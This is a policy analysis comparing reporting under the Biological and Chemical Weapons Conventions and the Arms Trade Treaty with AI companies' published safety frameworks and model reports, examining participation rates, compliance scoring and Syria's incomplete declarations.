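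The interviewers worked from a common list of topics but let each person spend more time on what mattered to them. Four researchers then tagged passages in the transcripts and notes, using 73 codes for such things as the subject, the speaker's attitude to it and the obstacles to changing it. They concentrated on codes that came up in at least ten interviews, and on those that came up at very different rates in interviews with delegations and with independent experts. They also kept some topics they had judged important beforehand.

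This is a reasonable way to find out which problems people in the field know about. It can't show how many governments have each problem, and Shearer and colleagues caution against reading it that way. A bigger problem is that most of the delegations that agreed to talk were from states that already file. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly, three with states that had just started, and only three with states that file irregularly, rarely or never. Most of the evidence about non-filers is therefore second-hand, or comes from filers remembering how they began. Feakes and his deputy were also interviewed, so the study and the ISU's own statements are not entirely independent.

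### Is filing a duty?

The 1986 conference set up the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation", and governments still disagree about whether "politically binding" means they must file. Shearer and colleagues found substantial support for both views, including among delegations.

Those who think states have a duty to file argue that states should keep a commitment even if no court can enforce it. They add that review conferences agreed the measures by consensus, just as they agree the dates of future meetings and the collection of each state's annual contribution. Those who disagree point out that the treaty never mentions the returns. Some interviewees thought a legal obligation would bring in more returns, but several would accept one only as part of a wider deal that included verification.

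The rules are vague even on simple points. In August 2025 Germany asked when a new member state should send its first return. Feakes had no precise answer and thought it depended partly on the state.

Doubt about whether states must file probably discourages some filing. An official who needs information from a busy defence ministry has a weaker case if the ministry can reply that filing is voluntary. But the dispute over this duty cannot explain the recent rise in returns, because their legal status has not changed since 1986.

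### The work behind a first return

A government that has never filed must work out which laboratories and programmes in its ministries, universities and companies to declare, who runs them and whom to ask there. Many interviewees said this makes the first return far more work than later ones, which officials usually produce by updating the previous year's.

The ISU's poll of national contact points at a Geneva workshop in late 2024 gives some idea of the effort of preparing a return. A third of those who answered said they spent more than two weeks on it, and another fifth said two weeks. Almost half said they had only a basic knowledge of the task and needed guidance, or would need significant help. Officials who missed the workshop may well feel less prepared.

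States can also have to repeat the initial work of learning to file. In the same poll, 42 per cent of respondents had worked on returns for only one or two years. When the one official who knows the forms moves to another post, a successor may have to begin almost from scratch. That would help explain why so many states have filed once or twice and then stopped.

Many national contact points have no legal power to demand information, so they depend on goodwill and may not get an answer even when they know whom to ask. Only 134 of 184 states parties had named a contact point by December 2022, according to UNODA's *Summary Report Training Course for BWC National Contact Points*. Some countries also told the ISU that they could not collect everything by the 15 April deadline.

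The same few people often have other reports to write. Interviewees mentioned the reports that states send the UN under Security Council Resolution 1540, which is meant to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and the yearly self-assessments under the International Health Regulations. Both cover some of the same laboratories and laws as the CBM return. An official could in principle collect the information once and reuse it, but that requires knowing all the reports well enough to see where they overlap, and a small country may have nobody with time to learn them.

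Secrecy seems a weaker explanation for missing returns. A government with something to hide can file and leave it out, as the Soviet Union did, and not filing may attract more suspicion than an unremarkable return. A few states may not file because they don't trust other governments with the information, but that would hardly explain the missing returns from dozens of small countries with no high-security laboratory.

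### Why low participation can sustain itself

Even if filing takes little work, states have little reason to do it when it seems to achieve nothing. According to Shearer and colleagues, many states see little value in the returns because too few governments file, the contents may be wrong and hardly anyone analyses them. Some of the information is also available sooner elsewhere. For example, anyone can follow disease outbreaks on ProMED, an online alert service, months before they appear in a return. One interviewee recalled estimates that translating all the returns by hand would cost about a million dollars a year, nearly half of the convention's annual budget.

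Shearer and colleagues see a feedback loop. When few states file, the returns provide little information about the world, so officials find it harder to justify the time they spend on them. Fewer states then file, and the returns become even less useful. Shearer and colleagues hope the loop can also work in reverse, with greater use of the returns attracting more filers, which would make the returns more useful.

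A small model makes the loop exact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from their study. Suppose a state files when

*d* + *v* × *s* > *c* + *f*

Here *d* is the domestic benefit of filing, such as learning what the country's own laboratories do. The share of other states that file is *s*, and *v* is what their returns would be worth to the state if all of them filed. The yearly burden of filing is *c*, and *f* is the extra burden of a first return, which is zero for a state that has filed before.

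Suppose there are 101 states, so that each state has 100 others, and let *v* be 20, *c* be 10 and *f* be 4. Thirty states have filed before and have a domestic benefit of 12, so they file regardless of what other states do. The other 71 have never filed and have a domestic benefit of only 2.

If only the 30 states file, each of the other 71 would get a benefit of 2 + 20 × 0.30 = 8 from filing. A first return costs 14, so they don't file. If all 101 are already filing, each of the 71 gets a benefit of 2 + 20 × 1 = 22 at a yearly cost of 10, so they all continue. The same countries, with the same costs and benefits, can therefore settle at 30 returns a year or at 101.

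Enough outside help can move these states from the low outcome towards the high one. A newcomer will start without help only if more than 60 others file, but a state that has filed once will continue if more than 40 others do. If a donor pays some of the 71 to file for one year and then stops, those states will therefore keep filing as long as more than 40 others do.

| Newcomers helped | Others filing, for each newcomer | Its benefit from filing again (cost 10) | States filing in the end |
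|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 8.8 | 30 |
| 20 | 49 | 11.8 | 50 |
| 35 | 64 | 14.8 | 101 |

With five newcomers, all five stop filing as soon as the money runs out. With 20, the newcomers keep filing, but a first return is still too expensive for the 51 states that have never filed, and participation stays at about half. With 35, a total of 65 states file, and the benefit to each remaining state is 15, just above the cost of a first return, so they all join.

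Whether the real convention works like this depends mainly on *v*. If *v* were 5, the 71 could never get more than 7 from filing, and all of them would stop filing when the help stopped. *v* may be low, since most of the contact points polled in 2024 rarely or never looked at other states' returns. But other states' filing may matter even to a government that never reads a return, because failing to file is more conspicuous when most others have filed.

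The model also counts every return equally, whereas a government probably cares far more about its neighbours' and rivals' returns than about the total. Participation has climbed by a few states a year, without a sudden jump. This looks more like filing becoming less burdensome for one country after another than like a tipping point, although participation would also climb more gradually in a model with a wider mix of states.

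### Did training raise the numbers?

Since 2022 the ISU has concentrated on making it easier for states to file. By August 2025 it had held 55 training activities on CBMs at the request of governments, with 1,888 participants from 145 states parties. It aims the training at states that have never filed or file irregularly. Experts from 22 states have helped by explaining how their own countries prepare reports. The ISU also offers an online course and gives governments feedback on their reports. Cuba, Britain and the United States have each offered assistance too.

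The unit relaunched its electronic filing system in March 2024, with simpler submission and a better search function. The relaunch has probably helped readers more than it has increased participation. Only 30 of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 came through the system, and most of the rest came by email. Shearer and colleagues note that readers can translate only public returns, because the translation tool relies on outside software.

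Feakes told delegates that the rise in returns was "very much the result of increased outreach", along with greater interest among states. The timing gives his explanation some support. The yearly total grew by an average of 3.5 returns a year between 2017 and 2021, and by seven a year between 2021 and 2024. The growing number of first-time filers is also consistent with his explanation.

But the increase began well before 2022, and other things besides training changed that year. Governments had just been through a pandemic, which gave many of them new reasons to find out what their laboratories were doing. The 2022 review conference also put CBMs on the agenda of a new working group, and the 2016 conference had coincided with a temporary peak in returns.

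There is no control group of similar untrained states against which to measure the effect of training. The trained states make up more than three-quarters of the membership, and the rest probably include both experienced filers who need no help and governments that don't want any. Training also goes to states that ask for it, and those states are presumably already thinking of filing. Training does not always lead to filing, at least not quickly. By August 2025, 145 states had sent people for training, but only 108 states had filed by mid-September, so at least 37 of the trained states had not filed that year.

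The ISU could use its own records to compare the date of each country's first training with the dates of its returns. This would show whether countries tend to start filing soon after training or were already filing before it. Countries trained later could serve as a rough comparison for those trained earlier.

Shearer and colleagues found that, of the 128 states that had filed their first return by 2020, 88 (69 per cent) filed in at least half of the following years up to 2023. Excluding states that began filing in the first five years, the figure was 54 of 90 (60 per cent). They take this as evidence that the first return is the main hurdle, and that helping states file it should have lasting effects.

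The first return may be the hardest, but the figures would look much the same if it were no harder than the tenth, because states that care about the convention or have capable ministries are more likely both to start filing and to continue. In that case, help could bring in states that would not have started alone and are more likely to stop, as many states in the record have. A better test would be whether states that started with help keep filing as often as those that started without it, so the nine newcomers of 2025 will be worth watching.

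Feakes warned that the progress could be reversed if voluntary contributions, which pay for most of the outreach, did not continue. If only the first return is hard, though, states that have filed one should be able to manage alone. Staff turnover may explain why they would still need help, since a country that loses its trained official needs training again. The ISU also has an interest in the warning, and Feakes went on to suggest that states might pay for some of this work from their regular contributions. He is probably right that occasional donations are a poor way to fund a yearly task.

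### Why the forms have hardly changed

States are sending more returns, but on forms they last revised substantially in 1991. In 2012 and 2013 they discussed how to widen participation, and from 2018 to 2020 they discussed the quantity and quality of returns, but they changed none of the forms. Delegates in the second round of talks could reach conclusions only by consensus (United Nations, 2018). The same rule applies to the current Working Group on strengthening the convention, so a single government can block changes to a form.

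Objections are common because the returns are part of a much older dispute about verification. States began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. According to Shearer and colleagues, many people involved with the convention believe that progress on CBMs would hinder verification. Many governments also want to strengthen the treaty as a whole, which makes it hard to improve the forms separately.

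Russia, for example, wants states to report their military work abroad and list factories that make animal vaccines. Several interviewees thought the motive was political and feared that reporting work abroad would cast suspicion on ordinary laboratory aid to poorer countries. One was interested in the information in principle but couldn't take the proposal seriously because of who was making it and why. The animal vaccine proposal deserves more attention, given the agriculture ministry's part in the Soviet programme, but it has probably suffered from being presented alongside the proposal on military work abroad.

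New questions also mean more work for the officials who answer them, and interviewees repeatedly warned that longer forms could lead states to stop filing.

None of these obstacles applies to training. A government can send an expert to help a neighbour, or make its own return public, without asking anyone's permission. This is probably why participation has improved so much while the forms have stayed the same.

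### What states provisionally agreed in August 2026

The Working Group has been trying since 2023 to agree a set of recommendations for the 2027 review conference. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, contained six paragraphs on CBMs and transparency. Their main proposals were:

- The ISU would set up a training programme, run regular courses and maintain an informal network of experts to help states file.
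- States that struggle with the forms could file them step by step "as an interim measure", and would send complete returns as soon as feasible.
- The ISU would compile "factual information" on the returns so that states could identify trends and see where countries need help.
- States would begin a review of the forms at the 2027 conference and repeat it once in every five-year cycle.
- States would consider other voluntary transparency measures, and the ISU would keep a record of the lessons from them.

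Some of the details reflect arguments about money. An earlier version provided for training courses in Geneva, which the chair described as one of the most expensive cities in the world. The October draft replaced these with online, regional and national courses. It also left funding for the network of experts voluntary, as Iran had asked, but allowed the ISU to pay for courses partly out of the contributions that all members owe. That would partly address Feakes's concern about relying on donors.

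Most of these proposals would make filing easier, especially the first time. Compiling information from the returns might make them a little more useful to readers. But the draft did not settle whether filing is a duty, give contact points new domestic authority, or create a procedure for asking a state about gaps in its return.

The section was still in dispute when the group met again in August 2026. Russia wanted the text to state that the review would consider proposals states had already made, including its own, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Peru led a small group that tried to balance new CBMs with the voluntary measures, and reported only "slight progress" on the fourth day.

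On the last day, 21 August, Peru offered a compromise paragraph. The United States and Iran both asked for more time. Australia did the same that afternoon because its small delegation had not been able to attend every group, but it sent word before the meeting ended that it had no objection. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, then declared the paragraph agreed, according to the United Nations transcript, which completed the section on CBMs. Because the compromise concerned the balance between new CBMs and voluntary measures, the agreed text may differ from the October draft on those points in particular.

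The agreement is provisional. Delegations accept each paragraph *ad referendum*, so no state has to stand by what it accepted if they do not later accept the whole report. By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. The previous December, only around half had formal agreement, according to CBW Events (2025). The remaining disputes had little to do with CBMs and concerned trade sanctions, who could pay into a fund for international cooperation, and whether the new bodies that the report would create must also decide by consensus. Any one of these disputes could still block the whole report, including the CBM text.

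The group had one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the annual meeting of states parties from 14 to 16 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to strengthen the treaty in a video message on the opening day, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). It was still uncertain then whether delegates would adopt the report.

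Even if states agree on the report, it will contain only recommendations, which the review conference must take up in 2027. Meyer warned in August that some measures might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, unless the group found a way for states to put them into effect at once. If states don't agree on the report, the ISU can still train officials under its existing mandate, but it will have to keep asking donors to pay for the training.

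## Do states report better when a treaty obliges them to?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) offers the best available comparison. Its 193 states parties include nearly all the governments in the BWC, but the CWC makes reporting a legal duty, and inspectors from the OPCW in The Hague can check some of the reports. Governments file these chemical reports more punctually than their biological ones. It is harder to say whether the chemical reports are also more truthful, since Syria hid part of its arsenal from the inspectors for 11 years.

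### What states must declare

A state that joins the CWC has 30 days to make an initial declaration. It must say whether it has chemical weapons or the factories to make them, and describe the parts of its civilian chemical industry that the treaty covers. It must then destroy any weapons it has, under inspection.

After that, Article VI requires yearly declarations about industry. The treaty sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or their ingredients and that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers bulk chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. States must also declare other plants that make organic chemicals in large amounts, and these account for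 more than four-fifths of all declared sites.

The industry figures below come from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The figure for initial declarations comes from its annual report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| Declaration | Deadline | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration | 30 days after the treaty takes effect for the state | 192 of 193 states had filed by the end of 2024 |
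| Industry, past year | 90 days after the year ends | For 2024, 101 states filed, 76 of them on time. For 2025, 72 filed on time |
| Schedule 1 sites, coming year | 90 days before the year begins | For 2026, 24 states filed, 21 of them on time |
| Schedule 2 and 3 sites, coming year | 60 days before the year begins | For 2026, 41 states filed, 39 of them on time |

Two other duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention get less attention. Article X(4) requires every state to report, within 120 days of the end of each year, on its programmes for protecting people against chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to tell the OPCW what laws it has passed to carry out the treaty, but sets no yearly deadline.

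### Who files, and when

The 101 states that filed an industry declaration for 2024 make up 52 per cent of the membership, which is lower than the BWC's recent participation rate. That comparison is unfair to the CWC, though, because a state with no relevant industry or trade has nothing it must declare each year. (Eleven of the 101 filed anyway, to say so.)

A better measure is the share of states with known plants that report on them. At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared plants in the large "other" category. According to the OPCW, 96.3 per cent of such states updated their lists at least in part that year, and the updates covered 99.5 per cent of the plants. But the lists come from earlier declarations, so the measure leaves out any plant that was never declared.

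The declarations for 2023 listed 124 states as buyers or sellers of Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states filed a declaration in 2024, so at least 22 of the trading states filed nothing that year. Many of them probably bought too little to have to declare it, so it is unclear how many broke the rules.

About three-quarters of the industry declarations arrive on time. Of the 25 states that missed the March 2025 deadline, nine filed within eight days and only four took more than four months, a much smaller share than in the BWC. Kuwait was the slowest, sending its 2024 declaration on 30 March 2026, the day before the next one was due, but it filed the next one on time.

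Lateness tends to persist. Seventeen of the 25 late filers had not filed by the following year's deadline either. They include Denmark, Ireland and Singapore, which do not lack competent officials.

The same government can also behave differently under the two treaties. In the 2010s Iran and Pakistan both went years without filing a BWC return. Both sent their 2024 chemical declarations before the deadline, Iran by almost four weeks. (Iran did miss the deadline of 31 March 2026, but by then it had been at war for a month.) This compares only two countries, in different years, but the difference is what one would expect if a legal duty mattered.

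The duty to report probably works mainly through national law. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how Britain builds its declarations from information that companies, universities and government bodies submit. The Act lets officials require this information, whereas many of the people who compile BWC returns must rely on voluntary cooperation.

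The legal duty seems to achieve less when no company has to supply the facts and no inspection follows. The CWC's closest equivalent to the BWC's form on biological defence programmes is the Article X(4) report. States agreed on its format only in 2004, seven years after the treaty came into force. Many of the 193 states don't send one in a typical year, and review conferences have had to urge them to start. Article VII, which requires states to report the laws they pass to implement the treaty, has a similar record. By the early 2020s, roughly three in five states had reported laws covering all the basic measures on the OPCW's list.

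### A slow start

The CWC's industry reporting was much worse at first. The treaty came into force in April 1997 with 87 members, whose initial declarations were due by the end of May. Many members missed the deadline, and some of the declarations that arrived were incomplete.

The United States declared its weapons promptly but its chemical industry three years late, because it had no law compelling companies to hand over the information. Congress passed one in October 1998, the detailed regulations took another year, and the industry declarations reached The Hague in the spring of 2000. In the meantime, inspectors visited factories in other countries but not American ones, and the other countries complained.

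A treaty duty therefore binds a government straight away, but the government might not report until it has passed its own law. States recognised this in 2003, when they adopted a plan to get the missing national laws written.

In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states that oversees the treaty between yearly conferences, adopted a decision asking every state to meet its declaration deadlines. It also asked any state that expected trouble meeting them to tell the OPCW's staff as early as possible and explain why. The staff now report to the Council on which states are late, in papers such as the *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), and publish the date of each state's filing.

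This polite pressure seems to have had only modest effects. Nearly two decades later, about a quarter of the yearly industry declarations still arrive late. Only three states (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore) gave notice of difficulties before the March 2026 deadline, and all three had been late the year before. If about 100 states eventually file, as in the two previous years, the other 25 or so late filers missed the deadline without giving notice.

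### Two reports of the same shipment

The CWC has one check that needs no inspector. When a scheduled chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing states may both have to declare it, so their declarations can be compared. If one state reports exporting 100 tonnes of a chemical and the other reports importing 60, neither figure looks wrong by itself, but the difference means that somebody made a mistake or 40 tonnes went somewhere else.

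Exporting and importing states often disagree. According to the OPCW, the declarations for 2023 included 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in quantities large enough to require declaration. Of these, 567 (70 per cent) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states.

Most of the mismatches probably come from differences in bookkeeping. A cargo that leaves port in December and arrives in January is recorded in a different year by each country. One government may rely on customs data and the other on company returns, or the two may treat a diluted mixture differently. OPCW staff can't tell from a mismatch which government is wrong, so they have to ask both.

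Hundreds of harmless errors make a real diversion to a weapons programme hard to spot, because it would look like another clerical discrepancy. States do better at reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. Governments declared 29 of these for 2023, and both the sending and receiving states reported 28 of them. Such shipments are few and plainly sensitive, and both governments normally have to notify the OPCW a month in advance.

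Comparing records also misses any shipment that both buyer and seller leave out, and any chemical that a state makes and keeps at home. BWC returns offer even less to compare, since they mostly describe laboratories and programmes inside one country, and no other government reports on those.

### What inspectors find in factories

In 2024, OPCW inspectors visited 200 of the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection. They concentrated on the most sensitive sites, visiting 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities but only 137 of the 4,441 "other" plants. At that rate, they would visit an ordinary chemical plant about once every 32 years.

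Inspectors recorded no uncertainty about compliance in any of the 200 inspections, but in 108 they recommended that the state add information to its declaration, and in 11 they raised issues that needed further attention. Three more visits were to plants that should not have been on the inspection list, because someone had filled in the declaration wrongly.

More than half of the declarations that inspectors checked on site were incomplete in some way, even though states had a legal duty to get them right, many had decades of practice, and they knew inspectors might come. The inspected sites are not a random sample, so the rate for all declarations could be higher or lower. But it would be surprising if BWC returns, which nobody checks, were more complete.

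The visits are also fairly light. Inspectors took samples for analysis at only six of the 200 sites. They mostly check that a factory is what its government declared it to be, which is better suited to finding mistakes than to finding a secret weapons plant. A state that suspects a secret plant can use the treaty's challenge inspection to demand a search of any site in another state at short notice, but no state had done so by the end of 2024.

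### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, a few weeks after sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes at the time. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 locations connected with its weapons programme. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014 to be destroyed. Inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

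Syria's declaration was false from the start. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to go through it with the country's officials, and over the next decade Syria amended it 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research and development sites, work on six more warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions.

The team raised 26 issues with the declaration. By the end of 2024 it had closed seven, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research centre in Barzah, near Damascus. When they returned for their eleventh round of inspections there, in November 2024, Syrian officials still gave no new information to explain it.

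Meanwhile the attacks continued. OPCW investigators identified Syrian perpetrators of chemical attacks in four reports between April 2020 and January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In July 2020 the Executive Council gave the government 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons for three attacks in March 2017, declare everything it still possessed, and settle the open questions about its first declaration. It did none of these. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The suspension had no visible effect on the declaration either, and in 2024 the government was still refusing access to investigators of the attacks.

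President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, besides the 26 locations the old government had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, and at least four appeared to be sites Syria should have declared.

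Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained one warfare agent, and a second set of samples contained another. The new government handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more in March. It had also told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a site near Aleppo, and it opened an investigation after they disappeared. The inspectors had to leave in March because of the regional war.

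They returned that spring, and in May they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several sites that the Assad government had never declared. Some were rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the findings "a momentous discovery".

Inspectors verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*). These were the first chemical weapons it had destroyed since 2014 (Kossaify, 2026, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). Syria destroyed the first missile in November, according to the state news agency (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

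The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In May, Syria had still not met any of the three demands made in 2020. The decision still seems reasonable, because a government that opens its predecessor's secret sites deserves different treatment from the one that hid them. But Israeli air strikes hit some of the old stockpiles after Assad fell, and Syria's envoy Katoub doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

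The inspectors in Syria removed a large declared arsenal in the middle of a civil war. They also reported, year after year, that the declaration was not accurate or complete, and they could point to specific gaps. Nobody had the standing to do that for the Soviet biological returns. But the inspectors couldn't search places that a hostile government kept from them. Similarly, Muammar Gaddafi left mustard-gas munitions out of Libya's 2004 declaration of its chemical weapons, and a new government admitted to them only after his fall in 2011.

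### The same arms trade, reported twice

Two reporting systems, one voluntary and one compulsory, cover nearly the same trade in conventional weapons, so they can be compared. Since 1992 the UN has asked all its members to report their imports and exports of tanks, warships, missiles and other major arms to its Register of Conventional Arms. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, obliges its members to file a similar report by 31 May each year, and they may reuse what they have sent to the Register.

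More than 100 states a year reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in the early 2000s. By the late 2010s, about half that number or fewer did, out of 193 UN members. When reporting is voluntary, a state can also easily stop in protest. China did so for about a decade because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan in the Register.

The treaty's members do better, but their record has slipped too. More than four in five of the states that owed a report for 2015 filed one, compared with roughly two-thirds for 2020. The number of reports grew a little over that period, but the number of states that owed one grew much faster, and the newer members were less likely to file. Some governments have also begun to keep their reports private.

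Legal duty may explain part of the treaty's higher reporting rate, but some of the difference must come from which states joined. A government that ratifies a treaty on arms exports is probably more willing than average to report them, and it might have done so without the treaty. The United States and Russia, two of the largest exporters, are not parties, yet both have reported to the voluntary Register for most of its history. A reader may learn more about where the world's weapons go from one voluntary US report than from compulsory reports by twenty small importers.

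### What a duty adds, and what inspection adds

The Arms Trade Treaty and the CWC's Article X(4) both impose a duty to report without routine inspection, so they give a rough idea of what the duty can do alone. It settles whether a state has to file, and it gives officials a reason to ask for a law requiring companies and ministries to supply the information. This seems to raise participation, at least among states that have the staff to respond, but it does much less for states that don't. None of these treaties has a convincing penalty for late reports.

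Inspection mainly improves the content of reports. Someone has to read a declaration closely before visiting the factory it describes, and the visit reveals errors that the state can correct. The BWC's support unit cannot do anything comparable. But most of this happens out of public view. CWC declarations are largely confidential, and in its annual report the OPCW still withholds the name of one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons stockpiles.

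Neither helps much against a government that is determined to lie and controls access to the evidence. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that states had declared, but that total did not include the bombs Syria had left undeclared.

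## Have AI developers published the safety information they promised?

Twenty companies have promised to publish a safety framework, and by December 2025 twelve of them had done so. That is 60 per cent, the same as the share of states that filed a BWC return in 2024, although a company need only publish a framework once and a state is asked to file every year. All the American companies that build the most capable models are among the twelve. But their frameworks and model reports leave out some of what they promised, and by mid-2026 four of them had weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

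### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to share information about risks. Only the sixth commitment called for public reports, which were to cover what new models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them.

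The commitments had no deadlines and nobody to monitor them. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything on the market, so a company whose new model only matched its rivals' had no obligations for that model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The second round came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to explain in it at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise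 to halt but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

Like the BWC's confidence-building measures, the Seoul commitments were public, collective promises that nobody could enforce. But each Seoul signatory designs its own framework, whereas the BWC uses the same forms for every state.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, keeps a list of the frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the December 2025 edition of its survey, lists twelve companies that have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

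According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing rules without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

The deadline seems to have helped. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and at least ten of the 20 signatories had published one by the end of the summit. xAI had only a draft, and it took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

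METR also checked each framework for nine elements, such as security for model weights and a schedule for testing. Readers can use its table to count how many companies published something close to what they had promised.

| Group | Companies | Share of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | 100% |
| Published a framework by December 2025 | 12 | 60% |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
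| Included conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |
| Included all nine elements | 6 | 30% |

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the company must add safeguards. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no such thresholds. The six companies with all nine elements are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

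The count overstates how much some companies have committed to, because a framework can contain an element while committing the company to very little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, gives examples. xAI's framework has thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

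The count also leaves out companies that never signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, made no promise in Seoul, and neither had published a framework by June 2026. Z.ai did sign but had not published one either, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework. The missing companies therefore include major developers, whereas many of the states that skip their BWC returns are minor. Several of these companies release models whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders have a particular interest in their safety testing.

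METR's December count may also be the last to cover purely voluntary behaviour. The institute links the fuller frameworks that five companies published in the first half of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

### Did companies keep their word to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of compliance. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what it promised.

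Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. For example, all the companies had committed to "protecting children". Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

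The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten companies. Companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments more closely, much as governments that ratify an arms trade treaty may be those that would have reported anyway.

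The scores varied even more between commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. But 11 of the 16 published nothing to show that they protected their model weights. (The study gives the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent. The individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

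A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Except in the sixth commitment, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Meanwhile, fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Full marks given for that reason resemble the BWC returns that consist only of ticked boxes.

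The study measures how much of its compliance a company has documented in public. Wang and colleagues think companies should have been required to document their compliance from the start, for instance by reporting after six months what they had done about each commitment. That seems right, because without such a rule outsiders can't tell a company that secures its model weights without saying so from one that doesn't secure them at all.

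### Late and missing model reports

Outsiders learn from a model report whether a company followed its framework for that model. In 2025, three large developers released well-known models without a report.

| Model | Released | Model report | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The release was experimental, and a report would come with general availability |
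| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model, so it needed no separate report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

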